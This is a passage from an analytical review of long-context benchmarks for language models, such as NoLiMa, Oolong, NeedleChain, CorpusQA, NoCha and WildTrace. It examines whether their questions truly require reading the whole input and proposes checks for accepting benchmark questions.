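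### NoLiMa: removing the shared words

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, kept the needle but removed most of the words it shares with the question. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about Saxony, the state Dresden is in. In the plain needle test, about 91% of the words in the question also appear in the needle, compared with 7% in NoLiMa.

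GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 10 of the 12 models fell to about half their short-text scores or lower. Llama 3.3 70B scored much higher when the question shared words with the text. At 32,000 tokens, it scored 98.5% when the question named the landmark or other key detail directly, 56.2% when the question required one step of association, and 25.9% when it required two. Offering four characters' names as answer options raised the one-step score from 56.2% to 93.1%, because the model could then look for the names.

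Newer models do much better. Banerjee and colleagues adapted some of NoLiMa's questions to texts of up to a million characters, or more than 200,000 tokens. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were nearly perfect on one-step questions, but models' scores fell more when they had to combine several pieces of evidence.

A model that reads every chunk will find Yuki, although a search for "Dresden" won't. Modarressi and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they prepared the texts. To remove any other passages that could answer a question, they had Llama 3.3 70B read the books in chunks of about 250 tokens and flag possible answers. As a check, they put needles into random chunks, and the model got 99.8% of these right. The same scan of the finished benchmark should get close to a perfect score, even though the model scored 42.7% when it read 32,000 tokens at once. NoLiMa is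 a better test of finding information than its predecessors, but each question can still be answered from a single chunk.

### Oolong: counting over the whole input

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about totals and trends. Its synthetic half combines items from ten text-classification datasets, each with a user ID and a date but no label. If the items were text messages, for instance, a question might be whether spam became more common after a certain date.

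*Trained Agentic Context Management* compares GPT-5.4, which read the full document, with its own small model. The small model splits the document in half repeatedly, gives the pieces to copies of itself and adds up the counts they return.

| Oolong, synthetic half | 10K tokens | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full input | 71.8 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Small model, 8K per agent | 60.6 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |

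Each length had only 30 questions, so differences of several points between the two systems could be due to chance. The fall in GPT-5.4's score is larger, but part of it may come from the scoring rule. A numerical answer that is off by *d* scores 0.75^*d*, so a 2% error scores 0.75 on a count of 50 (off by one) but 0.003 on a count of 1,000 (off by 20). Longer documents have larger counts, so a model with the same percentage error will score lower on them.

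When Bertsch and colleagues put the correct labels in the text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so classifying the items isn't the main difficulty. Many models also left questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. GPT-5 therefore scored much higher overall despite its lower accuracy on attempted questions. A designer should report refusals and unfinished answers separately, because they are weak evidence of how well a model reads.

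Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a system could label each item with a separate model call and total the labels with code. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing long inputs, has a built-in command that applies the same prompt to every item in a file. Bertsch and colleagues argue that real users tend to upload a long file and ask about it without dividing up the work. This is a good reason to test models on Oolong, but it doesn't support the all-at-once claim.

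*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 on 199 of the synthetic questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2% with the full input, 64.4% in a recursive system and 71.8% as a coding agent. Four of the 13 input lengths exceed GPT-5's context window, so the full-input score may be low partly because the model did not receive all of the text.

The other half of Oolong is harder to split up. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. The answers come from dice rolls and spells that fans recorded by hand. One question is how many cantrips (a type of spell) the players cast. The players may discuss a spell for many turns, return to it much later or change what happened, so a system that counts each chunk separately could count the same spell twice.

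GPT-5 scored 16 points lower on one-episode questions and 18 points lower on two-episode questions when it searched the transcripts by keyword than when it read them in full. The search agent had at most five steps, which isn't many for questions that often depend on dozens of details. An agent that read the episode in order and kept a list of spells would be a stronger test.

### NeedleChain: making every sentence relevant

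*NeedleChain* (Moon and Lim, 2025) leaves out the irrelevant text. One sentence gives a person's salary, such as "A received 320$ last week", and each of the others relates one person's salary to another's: B earns twice as much as A, C earns half as much as B, and so on. The question is how much the last person in the chain earned.

200 such sentences came to only about 2,000 tokens, but Qwen3-32B scored 47.5% when they were in the order of the chain, 4.5% when they were shuffled and 1.5% when they were reversed. It scored 99.5% when the 200 sentences gave unrelated salaries and the question was about one of them, so finding a sentence in a text of this length was not the problem. With 50 sentences, most of the models' mistakes were in the arithmetic, but the models increasingly left people out as sentences were added.

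These are older models, and Moon and Lim did little testing of models that reason at length, because one such model took over 30 minutes per question on chains of 100 sentences. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how 2026 models would do.

Every sentence is relevant, but a system needs only one at a time. It can search for the last person's name, find the sentence that links that person to someone else, search for that name, and continue until it reaches the known salary. There may be an even quicker way. In the paper's illustration, each link gives a person's pay as a multiple of the previous person's pay. If the whole benchmark follows this pattern, then

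answer = starting salary × 2^(number of "twice" − number of "half")

This formula does not depend on the order of the sentences, so a system could count the two words in each chunk, add the counts and ignore who is linked to whom.

Moon and Lim also let GPT-4o use code, and its score on shuffled chains of 50 fell from 61% to 54%. GPT-4o probably wrote bad programs. When it had to add up 50 unrelated salaries, code raised its score from 6.5% to only 72%, though a correct program would always get the sum right. Moon and Lim instead take the drop on the chains as a sign that only comprehensive long-context reasoning can solve them.

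### PredicateLongBench: separate axes of difficulty

Harder versions of a task often differ in several ways at once, which makes a lower score difficult to explain. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) starts from a simple search and varies it in one way at a time. In the main task, the model gets a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and has to find the only run of five in alphabetical order. Other versions ask for the longest ordered run, or add eight near misses, which are runs with two neighbouring words swapped in the middle. The paper also uses lists made from the words of real documents, where the runs are 6 to 10 words long.

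The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each model at its high reasoning setting.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings: find five in order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings: find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Random strings: eight near misses, scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings: eight near misses, near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
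| Real words: find the ordered run | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real words: eight near misses, scattered | 49 | 36 | 11 |

The drop from 97% to 23% is informative because the answer is the same in both versions. A model told to find a five-word run can stop at the first one, while a model told to find the longest run has to check the whole list and keep track of the longest run so far.

The effect of the scattered near misses is harder to believe. Five random words fall in a particular order one time in 120, so a list of 26,000 should already contain hundreds of near misses of this kind by chance. Eight more should hardly matter, yet Opus fell from 97% to 1%. The added near misses had much less effect on the lists of real words, where GPT-5.4's score didn't change. Something else about how the program inserts them may be responsible, which would be worth checking before anyone copies the design.

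These models were also limited to 16,000 output tokens, and running out was the main cause of failure. When the limit was 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score on the main task rose from 62% to 92%. Its score then fell to 10% when the list had 60,000 shorter words but the same number of tokens. Designers should therefore report how many items a model has to check as well as the length of the text.

Similarity search doesn't help here because the question doesn't resemble any part of the list. But a program can find the longest run in a few lines of code by comparing each word with the next. Chunking also works if neighbouring chunks overlap by enough words that no run gets cut in two.

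### CorpusQA: answers from a hidden table

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines real documents with computed answers. Lu and colleagues gathered financial reports and documents about universities and real estate, most of them rich in figures, and grouped them into collections of up to 10 million tokens. For some of the documents, three language models extracted figures from each one, and Lu and colleagues kept only the figures on which a clear majority of the results agreed. The figures went into a table with a row for each company or university. A language model then translated each question into SQL, a database query language, and the database computed the answer.

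One question is which companies have higher basic earnings per share than diluted (two ways of dividing profit among shares). The system being tested gets the documents and the question but not the table, so it has to find both figures for every company.

| Collection size | Gemini 2.5 Pro, full input | Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro, retrieval pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K tokens | 80.2 | 67.6 | 55.9 |
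| 1M | 50.7 | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| 4M | too long | 22.1 | 2.4 |
| 10M | too long | 11.1 | 1.2 |

The memory agent reads the documents in chunks and repeatedly rewrites a fixed-size set of notes. GPT-5 scored 82.0% on the smallest collections, slightly better than Gemini. Both models date from 2025, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

The retrieval pipeline's failure is strong evidence against picking a few chunks, but it was nearly inevitable at the two largest sizes. Lu and colleagues note that in most tests at those sizes the pipeline retrieved fewer chunks than there were documents, so it couldn't have included a figure from each document.

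They also say that memory agents are necessary at this scale. However, their method of producing the answers suggests a better system, which would extract the relevant figures from each document, store them in a table and query it with SQL. When people checked 1,000 extractions in each of two subject areas, they initially agreed with 94% and 99% of them, and a second review found the models correct in every disagreement. The extraction step therefore seems reliable enough for a system that already knows which figures it needs. The checks didn't cover the translation of questions into SQL, so they don't support the claim that every answer is 100% accurate.

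CorpusQA is good evidence that answering requires reading the whole text, at least for questions about every company. But a table of the relevant figures is far shorter than the documents, so CorpusQA gives no reason to think that a model needs all 10 million tokens in its context at once.

### What still solves each task

Most of the entries in this table are inferences from how the tasks work, since few of the papers tested these methods.

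| Task | Keyword search | Embedding retrieval | Reading every chunk and merging | Code without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle test | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| RULER, common words | Fails | Fails | Works with complete counts | Works |
| NoLiMa | Fails | May work, since similar texts often concern related things | Works | Fails |
| Oolong, synthetic half | Fails | Fails | Works if the labels are accurate | Fails without labels |
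| Oolong, game transcripts | Works for some questions | Untested | May count events twice | Fails |
| NeedleChain | Works one link at a time | A single search fails | Works | Works |
| PredicateLongBench, ordered words | Fails | Fails | Works if chunks overlap | Works |
| CorpusQA | Fails on large collections | Fails on large collections | Works with a table of figures | Works once the figures are in a table |

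A system that keeps the right notes can solve every task here except the game transcripts in one pass. None of those tasks requires comparing every passage with every other, as the contradiction task in CTC-Bench does, or noticing a detail like the mate's broken leg before anything shows that it matters.

### The cost of length itself

Even a local question can measure something useful about long inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming by inserting up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts at the beginning and the question at the end. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly.

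Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the filler with blank spaces generally reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. Du and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to the filler, leaving only the facts, the question and the distance between them. On a task of adding three numbers from a list of 50, Llama's score still fell from 97% to 47%.

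A model that can recite the facts when asked may not use them all when it solves the problem. The test with blocked attention is more convincing, because the input contained nothing else to distract the model.

Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation check on these models, so the reason for GPT-4o's loss is less certain. GPT-5.4's steady RULER scores suggest that extra length now barely lowers the best models' scores on simple lookups, though it may still lower them when the question requires more reasoning.

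Retrieval can remove the drop in accuracy that long inputs cause. When Mistral 7B first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem in a fresh prompt, its score on school mathematics at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. A benchmark of local questions can therefore measure this drop only when the model has to read the full input. The designer also needs the model's score on the evidence alone for comparison.

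## Choosing natural documents and writing questions about them

Someone has to find the evidence in a novel or an annual report, because no program has recorded where it is, as one would for a synthetic task. This can take longer than writing the question. Designers still use natural documents, partly because people give them to language models and partly because human writers spread information through a text in ways that generators rarely imitate.

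### What natural documents offer

Real documents contain many references that a reader has to follow. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe questions about professional PDFs in which the answer depends on a footnote three pages after the table it qualifies. A system that finds the table but misses the footnote will give a plausible but wrong answer. Another question requires the reader to use a serial number to choose the right wiring diagram before tracing a wire on it.

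Novels often leave the connection unstated. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presents NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about novels, with one true and one false claim in each pair. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. One true claim is that Emily Sparrow, in Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, was pregnant with John's child. The scenes set in 1966 leave open which of two men is the father. Emily's baby grows up and has a daughter, Annie, and late in the book John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim because the text never explicitly names the father.

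Natural documents also contain distractors that nobody planted. Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about stories from four collections, giving them either the relevant story or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, but the Gemini models' scores fell only slightly.

Redundancy is the other natural feature that generators tend to leave out. A report may give a figure in a table, round it in the summary and correct it in an appendix. Readers can use the repetition to check the figure. A designer who knows about only one of these places will misjudge what a reader needs to answer a question about it.

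### What natural documents cost

A natural document has a fixed length, so a designer can't easily tell how length affects scores. *WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 481 questions about incident reports and literary works of very different lengths. On questions about causes, the six best models averaged 44.6% for documents of 181,000 to 256,000 tokens and 75.7% for documents of 724,000 to a million. Longer texts are unlikely to be easier, and the gap probably arises because the two groups have different questions, and only 8 and 12 of them.

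Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, get around this by building documents of any length from natural parts. They take an article that comes with a question, add other articles of a similar kind until the text is nearly as long as they want, and shuffle the order. They drop questions that a model can answer without any text. They then measure how far a model's score falls from its own score on short texts. If *B* is the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and *S* is the score at a longer length, then

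LongScore = (*S* − *B*) / *B*

A similar calculation on RULER changes which model looks best. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.5 on short inputs and averaged 88.2 across lengths, a drop of 8.6%. Yi 34B fell from 93.3 to 86.3, a drop of 7.5%. Llama scored higher on both measures but lost a larger share of its short-input score.

LongScore is useful for comparing models, but a model that guesses at every length gets the same LongScore as a model that is always right, because neither becomes less accurate as length increases. Padding also doesn't spread the evidence over more text, since the original article is still enough to answer a question about it.

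Memorization is a bigger problem with natural texts than with generated ones. Most of NoCha's 67 books came out in 2023 or 2024, but Karpinska and colleagues made a public sample from classic novels because the recent books are under copyright. When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on public NoCha claims, it labelled 80.2% correctly without the books and 73.8% with 20 retrieved passages, where chance is 50% for single claims. They rightly describe the public sample as largely conquered, but the result is mostly evidence that models have memorized the classics. Recent novels solve the problem only until they appear in training data, so Karpinska and colleagues keep the rest of the dataset private and plan to add new books.

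NoCha's 1,001 claim pairs cost only $3,330, including checks, because the annotators had already read the books for pleasure. For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues paid annotators 100 to 200 yuan for each accepted question, depending on length and difficulty, and reviewers another 25 yuan.

Even then, the designer may be wrong about where the evidence is. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has 1,519 questions about professional documents that average 297 pages. Its question-generation pipeline listed an average of 9.13 evidence pages per question, but human experts marked only 2.30. The pipeline had kept a candidate question only if it seemed unanswerable whenever any one of its sections was removed. Yet the experts marked a single page for 416 of the final questions. Some of these may be among the 218 whose answer isn't in the documents, but the difference between the pipeline's page counts and the experts'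 is still a good reason not to trust a model's list of evidence.

### Whether synthetic scores predict natural ones

Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude from problems like these that designers should make synthetic text more natural instead. In their benchmark, LongBioBench, a program draws six facts about each fictional person from lists and inserts them into sentence templates written by people. The biography with the answer looks like all the others, so it doesn't stand out the way a planted needle does. The program can also create new people for every test and set the length of the text or the number of similar distractors.

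The reported correlation between LongBioBench and HELMET, a suite with more realistic tasks, is 0.853 across 12 models at 128,000 tokens. LongBioBench's correlation with RULER is only 0.559. These figures are encouraging but imprecise, since with 12 models the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from about 0.55 to 0.96. A high correlation also doesn't show that two benchmarks test the same ability, because stronger models tend to do better on nearly everything.

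Karpinska and colleagues compared five models' scores on NoCha and on the synthetic test RULER at 128,000 tokens. The models ranked in the same order on both when the NoCha prompt asked for an explanation. But Command R, an open model, scored 76.0% on RULER and only 19.6% on NoCha, where flipping a coin for each claim would give 25%. A synthetic test might therefore be enough to rank models, but it would be a poor guide to whether any of them can check claims about a novel.

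### Rules for question writers

The simplest way to force wider reading is to require a minimum amount of relevant text for each question. For QMSum, a meeting-summary dataset in SCROLLS, annotators had to write queries whose relevant text covered more than 10 speaking turns or 200 words. This rules out questions with a one-line answer, but 200 words are about 270 tokens, which fit in one ordinary chunk. The meetings average about 9,500 words, so a query can meet this minimum with about 2% of the average transcript.

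QuALITY uses a time limit instead. Some readers get 45 seconds to skim or search a story, while others read it without a limit. A question belongs to the hard subset if most of the timed readers get it wrong and most of the untimed readers get it right. At an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read about 190 words of a 4,000-word story in 45 seconds. The rule therefore excludes questions whose answers are easy to spot, but it can still include a question whose answer is in a single sentence that readers are unlikely to search for.

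Bai and colleagues combined a time limit with a test on models. Their annotators uploaded documents that they had read or used themselves and wrote a four-option question about them. Each question then went through two reviews:

1. Three models (GPT-4o mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) answered it. If all three were right, the annotator had to make it harder.
2. An expert tried to answer it with the document and a search tool. If the expert was right within three minutes, the question again went back.

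Annotators could revise a question up to five times. The review also checked that the answer was objective and correct. A final check of 70 questions found errors in two.

The expert review is a reasonable test of whether someone can look the answer up, but it measures how long the expert takes, so a question about a single dense tax clause would pass if the clause took four minutes to understand. The rules for writers also discourage questions that require counting large numbers of things. Such questions may be dull, but they are among the few that clearly depend on every page.

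The same review makes the human score look too low. Bai and colleagues report that experts answered 53.7% of the questions correctly within 15 minutes, while OpenAI's o1-preview answered 57.7% correctly. But they had sent back every question that an expert answered correctly in under three minutes, so the score leaves out the experts' easiest successes.

Chen, Wu and colleagues had five models draft questions, answers and worked solutions for LongBench Pro. Human annotators picked the best draft, checked it and corrected it. Two more annotators then reviewed each answer, using other models' answers to look for items that the original answer had missed. In an audit of 300 samples, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct.

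The audit also found that 99.3% of the samples had the right labels, including the label for full or partial context. But the task type determines that label, so the audit shows only that the samples match their task types. No experiment tested how much of the text each question needs. For example, finding every spelling error in a document counts as a full-context task, though a proofreader can do it while seeing only one page at a time.

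### NoCha's paired claims

NoCha's annotators wrote a true claim about a book and then a false one about the same event or character. The pairing keeps a model from scoring well by mostly answering "true" or mostly answering "false". A model that always answers "true" gets half of the individual claims right but no complete pairs.

Scoring claims in pairs also catches some correct answers that a model reaches for bad reasons. One pair on the NoCha website concerns a key found in a character's wooden chest in *The Tainted Cup*. A model rejected the true claim, writing that the key had not been in the chest. It then labelled the false claim correctly without disputing that detail. The second answer would have earned a point if the claims had been scored separately.

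Annotators labelled 121 of the pairs by the evidence needed, to find out how much of a book the claims depend on. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models got right. The full-book column combines results from six commercial models from 2024, and the other columns show results for GPT-4o given excerpts of about 285 words chosen by keyword search.

| Evidence needed | Pairs | Full book, six models | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
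|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| One longer passage | 48 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 43.8 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 58 | 41.6 | 25.9 | 29.3 | 41.4 |

With five excerpts, GPT-4o did no better than chance on the whole-book pairs. With 50 excerpts, or about 17% of an average book, it reached 41.4%, so some of these claims probably need several passages but not the whole novel. The labels are annotators' judgements, which Karpinska and colleagues didn't test by removing passages.

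The full-book column includes weaker models than GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost with retrieval. On the pairs that all six models could process, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the full book and 51.0% with 50 excerpts. The seven-point gap suggests that reading the whole book helped, though less than one might expect when nearly half of the labelled pairs require it.

### How PRELUDE and WildTrace look for scattered evidence

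In PRELUDE, Yu and colleagues use invented backstories that aren't in the novel, so no sentence in the book confirms one directly. Annotators who knew the books well first looked for a single contradicting detail. In one backstory, for example, Eustace Scrubb was born in London, but in the novel he was born in Cambridge. If they found no such detail, they asked whether the backstory made the plot or the character's behaviour unreasonable.

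An example of the latter is a backstory in which Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studies an Indian medical text and becomes an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it partly because Faria never shows any such expertise. A reader can confirm this only by checking every scene he appears in.

But the same group of 267 "global" contradictions includes backstories that merely clash with a book's style. In one, a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns magic that speeds up his marches. The annotators rejected it because the novel is largely realistic, and a reader could probably tell that from a few chapters.

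Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 20 retrieved passages, then only the one that seemed most useful, and measured how much of its lead over chance disappeared. On multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench, an earlier long-text benchmark, the score fell only from 85.0% to 84.0%, so most of those questions seem to be local. On PRELUDE it fell from 59.0% to 53.0%, which removed two-thirds of the lead over chance. However, PRELUDE's six-point drop was measured on about 100 questions, so luck could account for much of it.

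The PRELUDE experiments gave models either no text from the book or about 20,000 retrieved tokens, but never the full book. The books average 408,000 tokens. PRELUDE's questions may well require reading most of a book, but these results can't confirm it because they don't show how well the models would have done with the full text.

For WildTrace, Chen, Liu and colleagues split each document into overlapping windows, had models record the people, events and relations in each window, and linked the records into a graph. They then searched the graph for patterns, such as several causes of one outcome or two events that the text tells out of order. They wrote a question only after finding a set of connected clues to base it on.

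Of 3,506 candidate questions, 481 passed all nine checks. The most relevant checks here tested whether models could answer without the document, whether any one clue was enough, whether the answer still followed when one clue was missing, and whether the clues were far enough apart. Strong models also had to be able to answer from the clues alone.

One surviving question requires comparing two characters whom others wrongly blame because messages went missing. Jack Tanerton seems to have defied a refusal, but his aunt had burned the letter containing it. Mamie Lee seems to be an unmarried mother until her husband returns with their marriage certificate. GPT-5.1 earned 45.7% of the credit because it recovered much of Jack's story but missed most of Mamie's.

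The source has about 950,000 tokens. The five clues form two clusters, one for each character. The first cluster is at 9.2% and 9.3% of the way through, and the second is at 80.2%, 81.5% and 81.6%. The question's identifier suggests that the source joins several volumes of *Johnny Ludlow*, Ellen Wood's Victorian series of stories. If so, the question compares two episodes and the rest of the text is padding. The question also names both characters, so two searches might find all the clues.

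This is a well-made local question, because its five clues are enough to answer it. Most or all WildTrace questions are also local, because each had to be answerable from its clues. WildTrace therefore tests whether models can connect distant passages, and the best score, 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaves room for improvement. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test retrieval systems or agents, so nobody knows how much of the difficulty comes from reading the whole text at once.

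Their removal check can also miss a sentence elsewhere in the document that supplies the same fact as a clue, because it only takes the clue out of the marked set. Deleting the clue from the full text and asking the question again would detect this.

### Filtering by model failure

Many designers keep only the questions that models get wrong. Bai and colleagues' automated review is one example. Another is GDP.pdf, a 100-question benchmark that Mehta and colleagues use, which includes only tasks that at least two frontier models failed. This filtering takes little effort, removes easy questions and keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it is much less effective at selecting questions with widely spread evidence.

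Keeping only the questions that models fail might help little, judging by NoCha's labelled pairs. The six models got 290 of their 544 answers to these pairs wrong. Pairs that need the whole book make up 46% of all the answers and 50% of the wrong ones, while pairs that need one or two sentences make up 15% and 11%, so the filter would barely have changed the mix. Models fail on local questions for many reasons, including subtle wording and implied facts, and the filter can't separate these failures from those caused by a need to read widely.

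Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong also raises the share with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 3% of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, and a model gets 80% of the 970 sound questions right. If it fails all 30 faulty ones, the filter will keep 194 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to 13%. Human review has to come after the filter, as it did for LongBench v2. Checking a sample of the drafts beforehand would show an error rate of only about 3%.

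The filter puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. Suppose four equally good models each answer half of the questions correctly, independently of one another. The designer uses three of them as the filter and drops the questions that all three get right, which make up one eighth of the set. On the remaining questions, each filter model scores 43% (0.375 / 0.875), while the fourth model still scores 50%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the gap, but a model from another company may still look better because it makes different mistakes.

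LongBench Pro avoids some of this by using model failures to label difficulty. Chen, Wu and colleagues label a sample "Extreme" if at most one of five strong models answers it correctly. Those five models therefore get at most 20% of the Extreme samples right on average, but partial credit can raise their scores, and the limit doesn't apply to new models.

### An acceptance procedure

A designer can combine these checks to decide whether to accept a question. Suppose a company with 60 ferry routes publishes a 250-page annual report, with a ten-page summary followed by four pages on each route. At 400 tokens a page, that is 100,000 tokens. A question writer proposes two questions:

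- What caused the most cancelled sailings across the company? (Engine faults.)
- On how many routes did passenger numbers fall even though the company added sailings? (17.)

Both seem to require all 60 routes, but page 3 of the summary lists engine faults as the leading cause of cancellations.

| Test | Cancellations question | Routes question |
|---|---|---|
| No document | Survives, because models guess bad weather | Survives |
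| One chunk at a time | Fails on page 3 | Survives |
| Retrieval of 20 chunks | Fails, because page 3 ranks near the top | Survives |
| Removing evidence | Becomes a whole-document question without page 3 | Survives, if the designer edits figures as well as deleting them |
| Human check | One reader confirms page 3 in a minute | Two readers agree on 17 after an hour each |

The **no-document** test removes questions that a model can answer without the document. If the leading cause had been bad weather, a model might have guessed it, and the designer would have had to drop a question that may otherwise have been sound. This test often removes the most questions, and it removed 38% of WildTrace's candidates. It also pushes a benchmark towards obscure documents, which may be unlike the ones people usually ask about.

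When the model sees one chunk at a time, the designer rejects the cancellations question if the model finds the answer on page 3 repeatedly and not by luck. This rule also excludes other important questions, because authors put their most important findings in the summary. A benchmark without any questions that a summary answers will contain many that the report's author didn't think worth answering. An auditor would ask some of these, but others will be contrived.

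For the routes question, 20 retrieved chunks can hold the figures for about a third of the routes. If six of the 20 routes in those chunks qualify, a system could multiply by three and answer 18, so the designer should require the exact number. If the model reads long inputs badly, equal scores with retrieval and with the full report may lead the designer to reject a sound question.

**Removing evidence.** The designer first confirms that a model can answer the cancellations question from the complete report, then deletes page 3. The model now needs figures from all 60 routes to answer. The designer could keep the question by cutting only the sentence on page 3 that gives the answer, but the report would no longer be entirely natural, and the full text might still be online.

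The routes question shows a weakness in the usual removal test. Deleting the figures for one of the 17 qualifying routes changes the answer to 16, but deleting the figures for any of the other 43 leaves it at 17. The test would therefore mark those 43 routes as unnecessary, although a reader has to check them all. To test one of these routes, the designer should change its figures so that it qualifies. The correct answer becomes 18, and a system that skipped the page will still answer 17.

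Running all 60 changes three times each requires reading about 18 million tokens, while running a random ten of them three times each requires 3 million. Applying the deletion rule without edits would require fewer tokens, but it would reject most questions about counting or absence. It would also reject questions whose evidence appears in several places, which is normal in real documents.

To check a question, two readers work out the answer independently, then compare it with the answer key and look for sentences that give the answer away. For the routes question this takes two hours, about as long as NoCha's annotators needed to write 12 to 20 pairs of claims. The readers can correct a slip, but if they disagree about what the text means, the designer has to drop the question. Over time this removes many questions about motives, tone and responsibility. Karpinska and colleagues, for example,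 reviewed their claims for subjectivity and resolved unclear cases with the annotators. A benchmark of company reports may lose little this way, but a benchmark of novels could lose some of the questions that most require reading the whole book.
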